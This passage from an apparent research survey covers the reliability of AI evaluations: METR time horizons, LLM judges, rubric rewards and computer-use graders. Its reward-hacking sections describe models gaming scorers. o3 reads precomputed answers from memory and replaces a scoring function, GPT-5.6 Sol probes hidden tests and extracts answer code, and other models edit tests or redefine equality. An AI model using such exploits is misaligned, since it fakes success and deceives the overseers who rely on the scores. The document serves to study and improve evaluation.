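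To test directly whether stronger policies make it necessary to update the monitor, researchers could train copies of one policy with the tests alone, with an added monitor frozen at the start, and with an added monitor that is updated throughout training. Each version would need several runs, because a single run can collapse by chance. The researchers would then give all the trained policies the same evaluation in a sealed environment, independent of every monitor used in training. If the frozen and updated monitors gave equal results for a small policy but not for a much larger one, that would be good evidence that stronger policies make updating necessary.

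## METR's task scoring across model generations

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR has calculated horizons for models released since 2019, and they all depend on the scorers that decide whether each attempt succeeded. If a scorer accepts wrong work from newer models, the horizon rises even if the models are no better.

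### From scored runs to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most come from two collections called HCAST and RE-Bench. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. The model then attempts each task six times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

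P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and β determines how quickly success falls with each doubling of t. At t = h the probability of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

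The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in them as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, although their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

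### Reward hacking by o3

METR tested its tasks on people and language-model agents to check that the instructions were clear and the scoring was hard to cheat. The people had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who used the kind of exploit it later saw in models. Validation on human attempts would have made the scoring look very safe.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring code on some tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program o3 wrote searched the scorer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the running time. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

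METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, which it reports as 30.4%, and in only 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs. These runs used an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released, but METR saw similar behaviour in both.

| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 | 21 |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 | 28 |
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 | 24 |
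| Other RE-Bench tasks counted | 0 | 55 |
| HCAST | 8 | 1,087 |

o3 thus cheated about 40 times as often on RE-Bench as on the other collection. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function in RE-Bench may have made it easier to bypass and drawn o3's attention to the possibility. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to connect the model to them. The 30.4% includes attempts to cheat that failed to raise the score, so it is not the scorers' false positive rate.

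METR looked for hacks differently in RE-Bench and HCAST. In RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores, then read every run on the three tasks where it had found cheating. HCAST scores are capped, so METR had another language model search those runs for suspicious behaviour, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. When METR compared the two methods on runs from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both found the same two hacks. The language model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more.

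If the methods miss hacks independently, the standard capture–recapture estimate is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 hacks in total, so both missed only one. But both methods could easily miss a subtle hack with an unremarkable score, and the sample is tiny. METR concluded its counts might be far too low.

METR excluded the successful hacks it detected from its reported results. Currently, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and correct the scores. This review acts as a second verifier that can overrule the first, and the published horizon depends on it.

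### GPT-5.6 Sol

This correction mattered more as models improved. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that its successor, GPT-5.4, reached 5.7 hours under METR's usual rules and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The article is AI-generated, so these two figures are less certain than the others.

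*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (June 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

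| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the lowest estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

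None of the three treatments shows how often Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed in all of those runs, which probably makes the estimate too low, while any cheating the reviewers missed raises it. Discarding the runs assumes cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but models may cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passed the scorer, whether or not it cheated.

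In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In an August report on the incident, METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### The shortage of long tasks

The suite also contained too few tasks long enough to challenge Sol. An invented example shows how this magnifies the scorer's errors. A suite has 40 two-hour tasks and 5 sixteen-hour tasks. A model attempts each task six times and succeeds in 90% of the 240 short runs. In the 30 long runs, it succeeds honestly 9 times, cheats undetected 14 times and fails 7 times.

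With only two task lengths, the logistic curve passes exactly through both success rates. At 2 hours, the log-odds of success are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate at 16 hours is 30%, and the log-odds are −0.85. The log-odds fall by 3.04 over three doublings of task length, or 1.01 per doubling. They reach zero (50% success) after 2.17 doublings, at 2 × 2^2.17 = 9 hours.

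The last column of the table adds five 128-hour tasks, on which the model succeeds in 3 of 30 runs and never cheats. The example leaves out METR's task weights and its regularisation, a term that penalises extreme fits.

| Treatment of cheating | Success at 16 hours | Horizon without longer tasks | Horizon with 128-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| Discard | 56% | 21 hours | 17 hours |
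| Count as success | 77% | 186 hours | 25 hours |

Without the longer tasks, 14 of 270 runs change the estimated horizon by a factor of about 20. The success rate falls only from 90% at 2 hours to 77% at 16 hours, so the fitted curve is almost flat and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. One more success in the long runs would raise the last estimate from 186 hours to 560.

Adding the 128-hour tasks reduces the gap between the highest and lowest estimates to a factor of about two, because real data now constrain where the curve falls. The remaining gap comes from uncertainty about the runs with cheating. But if the model also got past the scorer by cheating in 14 runs on the 128-hour tasks, the highest estimate would return to about 220 hours, while the lowest would stay at 11. Longer tasks therefore narrow the range only if their scorers are reliable.

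METR's results show both problems. Even if the reviewers caught every case of cheating by Sol, the interval would still be 5 to 40 hours, because the suite can establish little about long tasks. The shortage of long tasks was known before Sol. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, counted only six tasks between two and four hours in the data behind one model's result, most of them from cybersecurity contests. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as the suite approached saturation. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

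The gap between 11 and 270 hours, however, comes from disagreement over what counts as success. A suite with the same tasks but better scorers would have produced one imprecise estimate for Sol instead of three incompatible ones.

### Does cheating rise with capability?

Cheating rates on ordinary tasks are hard to compare because someone has to decide which successes were honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In the one-off version, a test might require f(2) = 5 where the description implies 4. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the altered tests rejected both the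 original fix and an empty patch.

The instructions told the models to follow the description if it conflicted with the tests. Any solution that passes the tests has therefore broken the rules, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. Flaws in SWE-bench's original tests hardly matter here, since no solution that follows the instructions should pass.

Of the eight models tested, the more capable ones generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5, which performed best on the ordinary versions, cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models showed less of this improvement. The pass rate depends on both a model's willingness to cheat and its skill at cheating, so a weak model may score low because its exploits don't work.

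Cheating rates differed much more between benchmarks and between prompts than in these comparisons between models. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short, self-contained problems. Zhong and colleagues also compared several prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Switching from the loosest prompt to the strictest cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance on the ordinary tasks.

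METR had much less success with prompts. On Optimize LLM Foundry, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 80% when told "Please do not cheat." When asked to use only the methods that the designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95%, though with 20 runs this may not be a real increase. METR's prompts may have worked less well because they only prohibited cheating, while the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt also gave the model an acceptable way to stop. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12% when Zhong and colleagues let models flag a faulty SWE-bench task for human attention and end the run. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

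Newer results also differ widely between developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports on CheatBench, a 2026 benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The probability of cheating on it was 78% for Grok, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. These percentages aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, because the tasks and definitions differ. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 is more capable than any model that Zhong and colleagues tested, and its 11% rate doesn't fit well with a simple rule that stronger models cheat more. Training and prompts seem to affect how often a model tries to cheat more than capability does.

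Capability may matter more for whether an attempt to cheat succeeds and goes unnoticed. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which can be prevented by making the test files read-only. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that work despite this protection, such as redefining the equality operator so that any answer appears correct. Fully hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also lowered honest performance somewhat. Within a year, Sol was finding ways to learn about hidden tests in METR's tasks. The two environments differ, so this does not prove that stronger models have overcome the protection, but the earlier result is no longer good evidence that hidden tests are safe.

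Cheating is also harder to detect on complex tasks. The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. METR's combination of automated searches and human review may do better. But if it misses a similar share of cheating, even the 11.3 hours for Sol could be too high.

### The November 2026 update

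METR revised its measurements in November in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. This addresses the shortage of long tasks, but the task lengths are estimates, and any error in them would affect the time horizons.

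The update also includes open-ended tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none useful. METR had earlier found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test. Automatic scorers can therefore overstate the quality of honest work too.

When people score a task, there is no scoring program for the model to tamper with, but the scorers must be able to recognise bad work. METR warned in 2025 that detecting reward hacking can require familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code, and that it might lose confidence in its manual reviews.

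## Language models as judges of stronger language models

Test suites and answer keys are of little use for grading essays, medical advice or the look of a web page, and human graders are slow and expensive. Many developers therefore ask another language model to judge. In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees only the output and material prepared in advance. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement from judges that carry out checks of their own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that score one answer at a time. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this problem, but the scores can miss small differences and tend to change when developers replace the judge, which makes it hard to compare scores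 from different years.

A judge without a rubric forms an overall opinion of the answer. A rubric breaks the opinion into criteria, each with a weight w, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one (c = 1) or not (c = 0):

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give three points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and one for asking about other symptoms. An answer that does only the first scores three out of four. Judging whether an answer meets one criterion is usually easier than judging its overall quality, but the score doesn't reflect any strengths or faults that the rubric omits.

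It is unclear whether a language model can judge an answer it could not have produced, although a test suite can check a program that the suite's author could not have written. Zhou and colleagues found that judges without an answer key tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. A judge that works this way but can't solve the problem has no reliable answer to compare with.

### The number of expert labels a judge can save

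Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model succeeds at a task. Experts could label a random sample of its outputs. A judge can label many more for less money, but its verdicts may be biased. Some statistical methods combine the two sets of labels. If the judge accepts 85% of 100,000 outputs, and its acceptance rate on the expert-labelled sample is four percentage points higher than the experts', the corrected estimate is 81%. This correction removes the bias even if the judge is bad, though the estimate will then be imprecise.

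Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many labels such methods can save. Write b for the share of the model's outputs that experts accept, and ρ for the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. They prove that no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

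They then consider a judge whose rate of agreement with the experts is at least 1/2 and at most b. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 1/2, so the factor is at most 2. On yes-or-no questions, the judge's rate of agreement is its own accuracy and b is the model's accuracy, so the upper limit means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

The theorem assumes that verdicts are binary, that the experts label randomly drawn outputs, and that the method does not use the prompts' content. Dorner and colleagues also restrict their interpretation to tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, because otherwise the judge's agreement and the model's score are not comparable measures of ability.

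The proof of the general limit uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which caps how precise an unbiased estimate can be. Dorner and colleagues calculated this bound for a small sample with verdicts from both the experts and the judge, and a large sample with verdicts from the judge alone. A weighted version of the correction described above attains the bound, so no unbiased method can be more precise. The judge's verdicts predict a share ρ² of the variation in the experts' verdicts. Unlimited use of the judge removes that share of the uncertainty, and only more expert verdicts can reduce the rest.

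It remains to show that a judge of this kind cannot have a high correlation with the experts. Its agreement is no higher than that of a judge that accepts everything, which is b. Replace each verdict with the probability that an output with that verdict is correct, which does not lower the correlation. For an output with probability c, the expected squared error is c(1 − c), and the expected agreement is c² + (1 − c)², or 1 − 2c(1 − c). The average squared error is therefore half of one minus the average agreement. Dorner and colleagues show that the average agreement still cannot exceed b, so the error is at least (1 − b)/2. The variance of the experts' verdicts is b(1 − b), which gives

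ρ² = 1 − error / (b(1 − b)) ≤ 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ 1/2

The middle expression implies a tighter limit, a factor of 2b.

A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the tighter limit raises this minimum to 556. The table shows four hypothetical judges for such a model. Each agrees with the experts on 90% of the outputs and labels an unlimited number of them.

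| Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs accepted | Expert labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 17% | 98.1% | 937 |
| 45% | 95% | 824 |
| 100% | 88.9% | 556 |

Only a judge that catches every error comes near the limit. Agreement is the same in every row, so a developer who knows only the agreement rate can't tell how many labels a judge will save.

Using the judge without correction is worse, because it can rank models wrongly. A judge with 90% agreement can score a model 10 points too high or too low, so in the worst case two models must differ by 20 points before their order is certain. Leading models often differ by only a few points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge would need 99% agreement on each model to separate two models that are two points apart.

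A judge can rank the worse model higher. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A matches the judge's answers on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong, so the judge scores it at 95%. Model B matches on the 80 and on the 5 that both get wrong, so it scores 85%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when every model is right wherever the judge is right. In that case, correction methods also save little, because they reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 1.125, or from 1,000 to 889.

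When a real model, Llama 3 70B, judged ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, their ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving for many pairs of judges and models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of 2, and often far below, except when flagship models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Most of these judges were at least as good as the models they judged, so the limit seems to hold approximately even when the theorem's condition is not met. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

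### Varying the policy and the judge

The 17% in the table is the share of Qwen3-32B's wrong maths solutions that Qwen2.5-72B rejected in experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Judges caught fewer errors from stronger policies, but they did not get worse at recognising correct solutions. Most judges accepted over 70% of the correct solutions from every policy, and the share approached 100% for the strongest policies.

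Errors in the answer key can't explain much of the fall, though they could produce a similar pattern. A strong policy's "wrong" answers are more likely than a weak one's to be correct answers that the key contradicts. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors and 32% of those from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. If it accepts 95% of correct solutions and 32% of truly wrong ones, about four-fifths of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct to produce the 83% rate.

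To test their explanation that strong policies make fewer superficial errors, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini classify 98,782 wrong solutions. The share with contradictions, basic mistakes or no final answer fell as policies improved. Errors from strong policies were also harder to catch than those from weak ones under different grading prompts and with two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. Long reasoning helped these judges catch more errors on easy problems but did not remove the gap.

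This affects how much a judge can improve accuracy by filtering a policy's answers. Suppose a weak policy is right 50% of the time and a strong one 70%, and the judge accepts 90% of the weak policy's correct answers and 98% of the strong one's. With the measured false positive rates of 32% and 83%, the accepted answers are right 74% of the time for the weak policy and 73% for the strong one. Filtering removes nearly all of the difference between the policies because the judge rejects 68% of the weak policy's wrong answers but only 17% of the strong one's.

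Zhou and colleagues found something close to this in practice. On moderately easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points better than Gemma 2 9B before filtering by GPT-4o and only 2.5 points better afterwards. A small model with a strong judge may therefore be enough for a developer who wants cheap answers. But the judge adds least when a developer uses it to check the strongest available model, which is when the developer most needs it.

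How much a stronger judge helps depends on the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. A judge that guesses scores 50%. On problems that models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a judge's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve them, with a correlation above 0.9.

On hard problems, balanced accuracy soon stopped rising as judges got better at solving the problems themselves. Among maths problems that models solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Solving ability was also a poor guide on very easy problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. A judge that can solve a problem can apparently still miss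 a subtle flaw in someone else's reasoning.

GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a filter also shrank as policies grew stronger. With the strongest policies, neither judge raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 points. The experiments did not test the strongest models of 2026 as judges, so the level at which improvement stops has probably moved. But people also use stronger policies on harder problems, and it is not known whether judges improve faster than the problems get harder.

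On the hardest reasoning questions, some judges scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the following kind of reasoning. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects every correct solution. It also accepts half of the wrong ones, provided the policy's wrong choices are unrelated to the judge's. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%.

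### Shared mistakes

If the policy in that example always made the same wrong choice as the judge, the judge would accept every wrong solution and its balanced accuracy would be zero. How well a judge works therefore depends on how many mistakes it makes and how similar they are to the policy's.

Plain agreement between two models is a poor measure of this similarity, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. A better measure applies Cohen's kappa to the two models' answers. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies on questions with k options. If their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they give the same answer with probability

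pₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

With this value for chance agreement, kappa is 0 for unrelated mistakes.

If a policy and a judge each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 81 questions. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own then accepts one in 30 of the policy's wrong answers. If instead both are right on 86 questions and choose the same wrong option on 6, they agree on 92, κ is 0.57, and the judge accepts 6 of the policy's 10 wrong answers. The judge's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so testing the judge alone would not reveal the difference.

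*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that capable models resemble one another in this way, which makes them worse at overseeing one another. If so, a stronger policy and a stronger judge could both make fewer mistakes while the judge missed a larger share of the policy's remaining mistakes. In one of the paper's experiments, Gemma 2 27B judged about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Only seven of those models have more parameters than the judge, so the experiment is mainly evidence about judges that are larger than the policy.

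Dorner and colleagues cite some independent support for the premise. Earlier work on real-world classifiers found that when one classifier is better than another, it tends to be right almost everywhere the other is right. Rankings reverse in roughly this situation, where the judge shares every mistake the stronger model makes and is wrong wherever their answers differ.

One precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family. Zhou and colleagues mention a concurrent study in which judges from other families were particularly effective. This will help less if capable models from all families come to make the same mistakes, which a developer can check only by comparing the models' answers on questions with trusted labels.

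### Rubrics as training rewards

Checking whether an answer mentions a dose is easier than deciding whether the advice is good, so giving the judge a rubric might reduce the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tests what happens when a policy trains on medical and science tasks with rewards from a single judge that uses a rubric. A panel of three frontier models from different families provides the reference judgement.

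The design separates two reasons for a misleading score. The training judge may credit a criterion that the reference judges say the answer does not meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric may reward answers that are worse overall. To detect the second problem, the researchers also asked judges to choose the better answer without a rubric.

With weak training judges, the reward rose a great deal, but the gains did not carry over to the panel's scores. The policies exploited their judges more as training went on, and most of the exploitation involved a few recurring errors by the judge:

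- The judge gives full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some of them. For example, an answer might name a drug but omit the dose that the criterion also requires.
- It treats something implied as if the answer had stated it. An answer might mention drowsiness, and the judge might credit it with a warning not to drive.
- It accepts a loosely related passage, such as a remark about kidney disease where the criterion asks for a test of kidney function.

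(The medical examples are invented.) All three errors give too much credit, so a policy can raise its score by mentioning many topics without covering any of them fully.

Stronger training judges greatly reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it. The rubric stayed the same, so the reduction came from the judges' greater ability.

A stronger judge could not, however, make up for gaps in the rubric. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges that used it preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the policy before training. The trained policy improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, but its factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined.

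An invented case shows how this can happen with a perfect judge. A rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each met if the answer covers a particular topic. The model's original answer covers six topics accurately and scores 60%. After training, its answer covers all ten, but what it says about three of them is false. The judge applies the rubric correctly and gives it 100%. Engineers could add a criterion that penalises false statements, but the judge would then have to know which statements are false, which the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

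The reference judgements in this study also come from language models. Using three model families makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but all three could share a mistake. When judges with and without a rubric disagree, the judges without one could be wrong, though the decline in factual correctness is some reason to side with them.

The study also proposes a warning sign called the self-internalization gap, which is computed from the probabilities that the policy assigns to text and does not need a better judge. The gap tracked the reference judges' scores and showed when the policy trained with the weak judge had stopped improving. If it works for other tasks, it would be useful for the strongest policies, for which no better judge exists.

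### Judges that operate the work

A judge can also gather evidence that the policy did not supply. *The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, describes trying this for web pages, where the user cares about how the page looks and behaves. The judges used rubrics for function, visual quality, layout and ease of use. Static judges graded the source code without running it, and a policy could raise its score by writing longer code.

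The team's interactive judge resisted this exploit. It opens the page in a live browser, acts as a user would, and grades what happens. A thousand extra lines may look like thorough work to a judge that reads them, but they don't fix a button that does nothing. Dorner and colleagues cite several studies in which language-model judges preferred longer outputs regardless of quality, so the static judges' weakness was at least foreseeable.

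Letting the judge operate the page removes one exploit, but others remain. A policy might learn to polish whatever the judge usually clicks and neglect the rest. Judges that use screenshots to evaluate computer-using agents raise the same question of what evidence a judge should see.

The specification for a large software project leaves most details open, so no test suite written in advance can cover them. For these projects, the Qwen team used an evaluator agent that checks the policy's code against the specification over several rounds, choosing each check based on what the last one found. The team used the agent to select training data, and policies trained on its selection did consistently better than policies trained on the same amount of randomly selected data. This shows that the agent's verdicts contain useful information, but random selection is a weak baseline.

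The team tested its filter for software training tasks with a stronger judge and with more evidence. With three votes per task, Qwen-Plus had a precision of 74% and a recall of 79% at deciding whether a task's tests matched its instructions, while Qwen-Max, from a higher tier of the same family, had 73% and 77%. The best configuration, Qwen-Max with worked examples and the developers' own fix added to its context, had 76% and 87%.

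The percentages imply that only 47 tasks in the benchmark had matching tests, so recall rose from 36 to 41 tasks. But the additions lowered recall from 92% to 83% in a separate decision on whether the instructions were clear. Still, adding evidence made at least as much difference here as changing the model.

### The case for language-model judges

The optimistic view is that judges need not fall behind, because every stronger policy could also serve as a stronger judge, and developers can replace the judge with each generation. Zhou and colleagues' results on problems of medium difficulty support this view, as does the rubric study, in which policies exploited stronger judges less.

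The theorem covers judges exactly as accurate as the policy, so a judge that only keeps pace with the policy still reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most half. A copy of the policy is also the judge most likely to share its mistakes. The optimistic case therefore requires judges that are better at judging than policies are at the task, not just judges that match policies in general ability.

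That is a reasonable hope for many tasks, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, even though finding them may be infeasible. Dorner and colleagues name this as the main exception to their theorem and extend their result to cover it. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge with a tenth as many mistakes might, at best, reduce 1,000 labels to 50.

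The exception may also be common in practice. A new model succeeds only half the time on a hard enough benchmark. If a judge correctly classifies 95% of the model's good outputs and 95% of its bad ones, the developer needs 190 labels instead of 1,000. The theorem becomes restrictive as the model approaches a perfect score, because a judge with 95% agreement, for example, is less accurate than a model that succeeds 97% of the time.

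General ability does not seem to be enough for judging long pieces of work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in agents' runs on software, command-line and scientific tasks. They then asked six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find it. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on command-line runs. Larger models did no better, and accuracy fell on longer runs.

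Naming the exact step is a hard test, and even two human annotators did not always agree on it (kappa of 0.73). The judges were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, but each had a systematic bias. Some flagged too many good runs, and others missed real failures.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier called Scout on the labelled software and command-line runs. Scout located the first mistake in a run better than the frontier judges, and it also worked on scientific tasks, which were not in its training data. The table shows the success rate when Scout chose among several runs by the same agent.

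| Benchmark | Single attempt | Run chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data, not in training) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The agents were far larger than Scout, which could hardly have produced their work. So a judge can at least sometimes assess work it could not have produced. However, the gain is largest on a benchmark from Scout's own training domains, so the three-point gain on BixBench is a better guide to what Scout can do elsewhere.

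Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, found a similar benefit from training. Their judge, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters), reads a coding agent's run and predicts whether the result passes the tests. The runs come from a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Before training, the judge identified only 51 of 14,704 failed runs. Hu and Chong first trained it to imitate analyses written by GPT-5.5, then used reinforcement learning with the test results as the reference.

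| Judge | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

The untrained judge was less accurate than one that accepts everything (first row, calculated from the published counts), partly because nearly a tenth of its responses contained no readable verdict. The fully trained judge is clearly informative, but it accepts 36% of failed runs. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, using it would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 750. On one of the three task sources, its accuracy was 62%, below the 68% from accepting everything.

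These results support the claim that training on labelled failures can make a small model a useful judge of a larger one. They do not show that the judge stays useful when the policy changes, because Hu and Chong trained and tested it on runs from one policy. They list runs from other models as future work. They also used a set of tests as their reference, so the judge may have learned some of the tests' errors.

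A direct test would train a judge on runs from one generation of agents, freeze it, and measure its false positive rate on the next generation's runs. Researchers could then give copies of the judge different advantages, such as a stronger base model, a browser or terminal, or a few hundred new labels. If the stronger base model alone kept the false positive rate down, judges would be improving along with agents, as the optimists expect. If only the new labels kept it down, developers would have to pay experts to label more runs for every generation.

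## Graders for agents that use a computer

An agent that operates a computer receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of steps. A verifier must decide whether the agent did what the user asked. The decisive evidence may appear in only one of a hundred screenshots, or not on the screen at all. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that success often depends on saved files, settings or metadata, so a screenshot can look right while the software's state is wrong. Many tasks have several valid solutions, and live websites change from one run to the next.

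Some benchmarks use programmatic graders, which inspect the final state with code written for each task. Others give a record of the run to a language model that can read images.

### WebVoyager's grader and WebJudge

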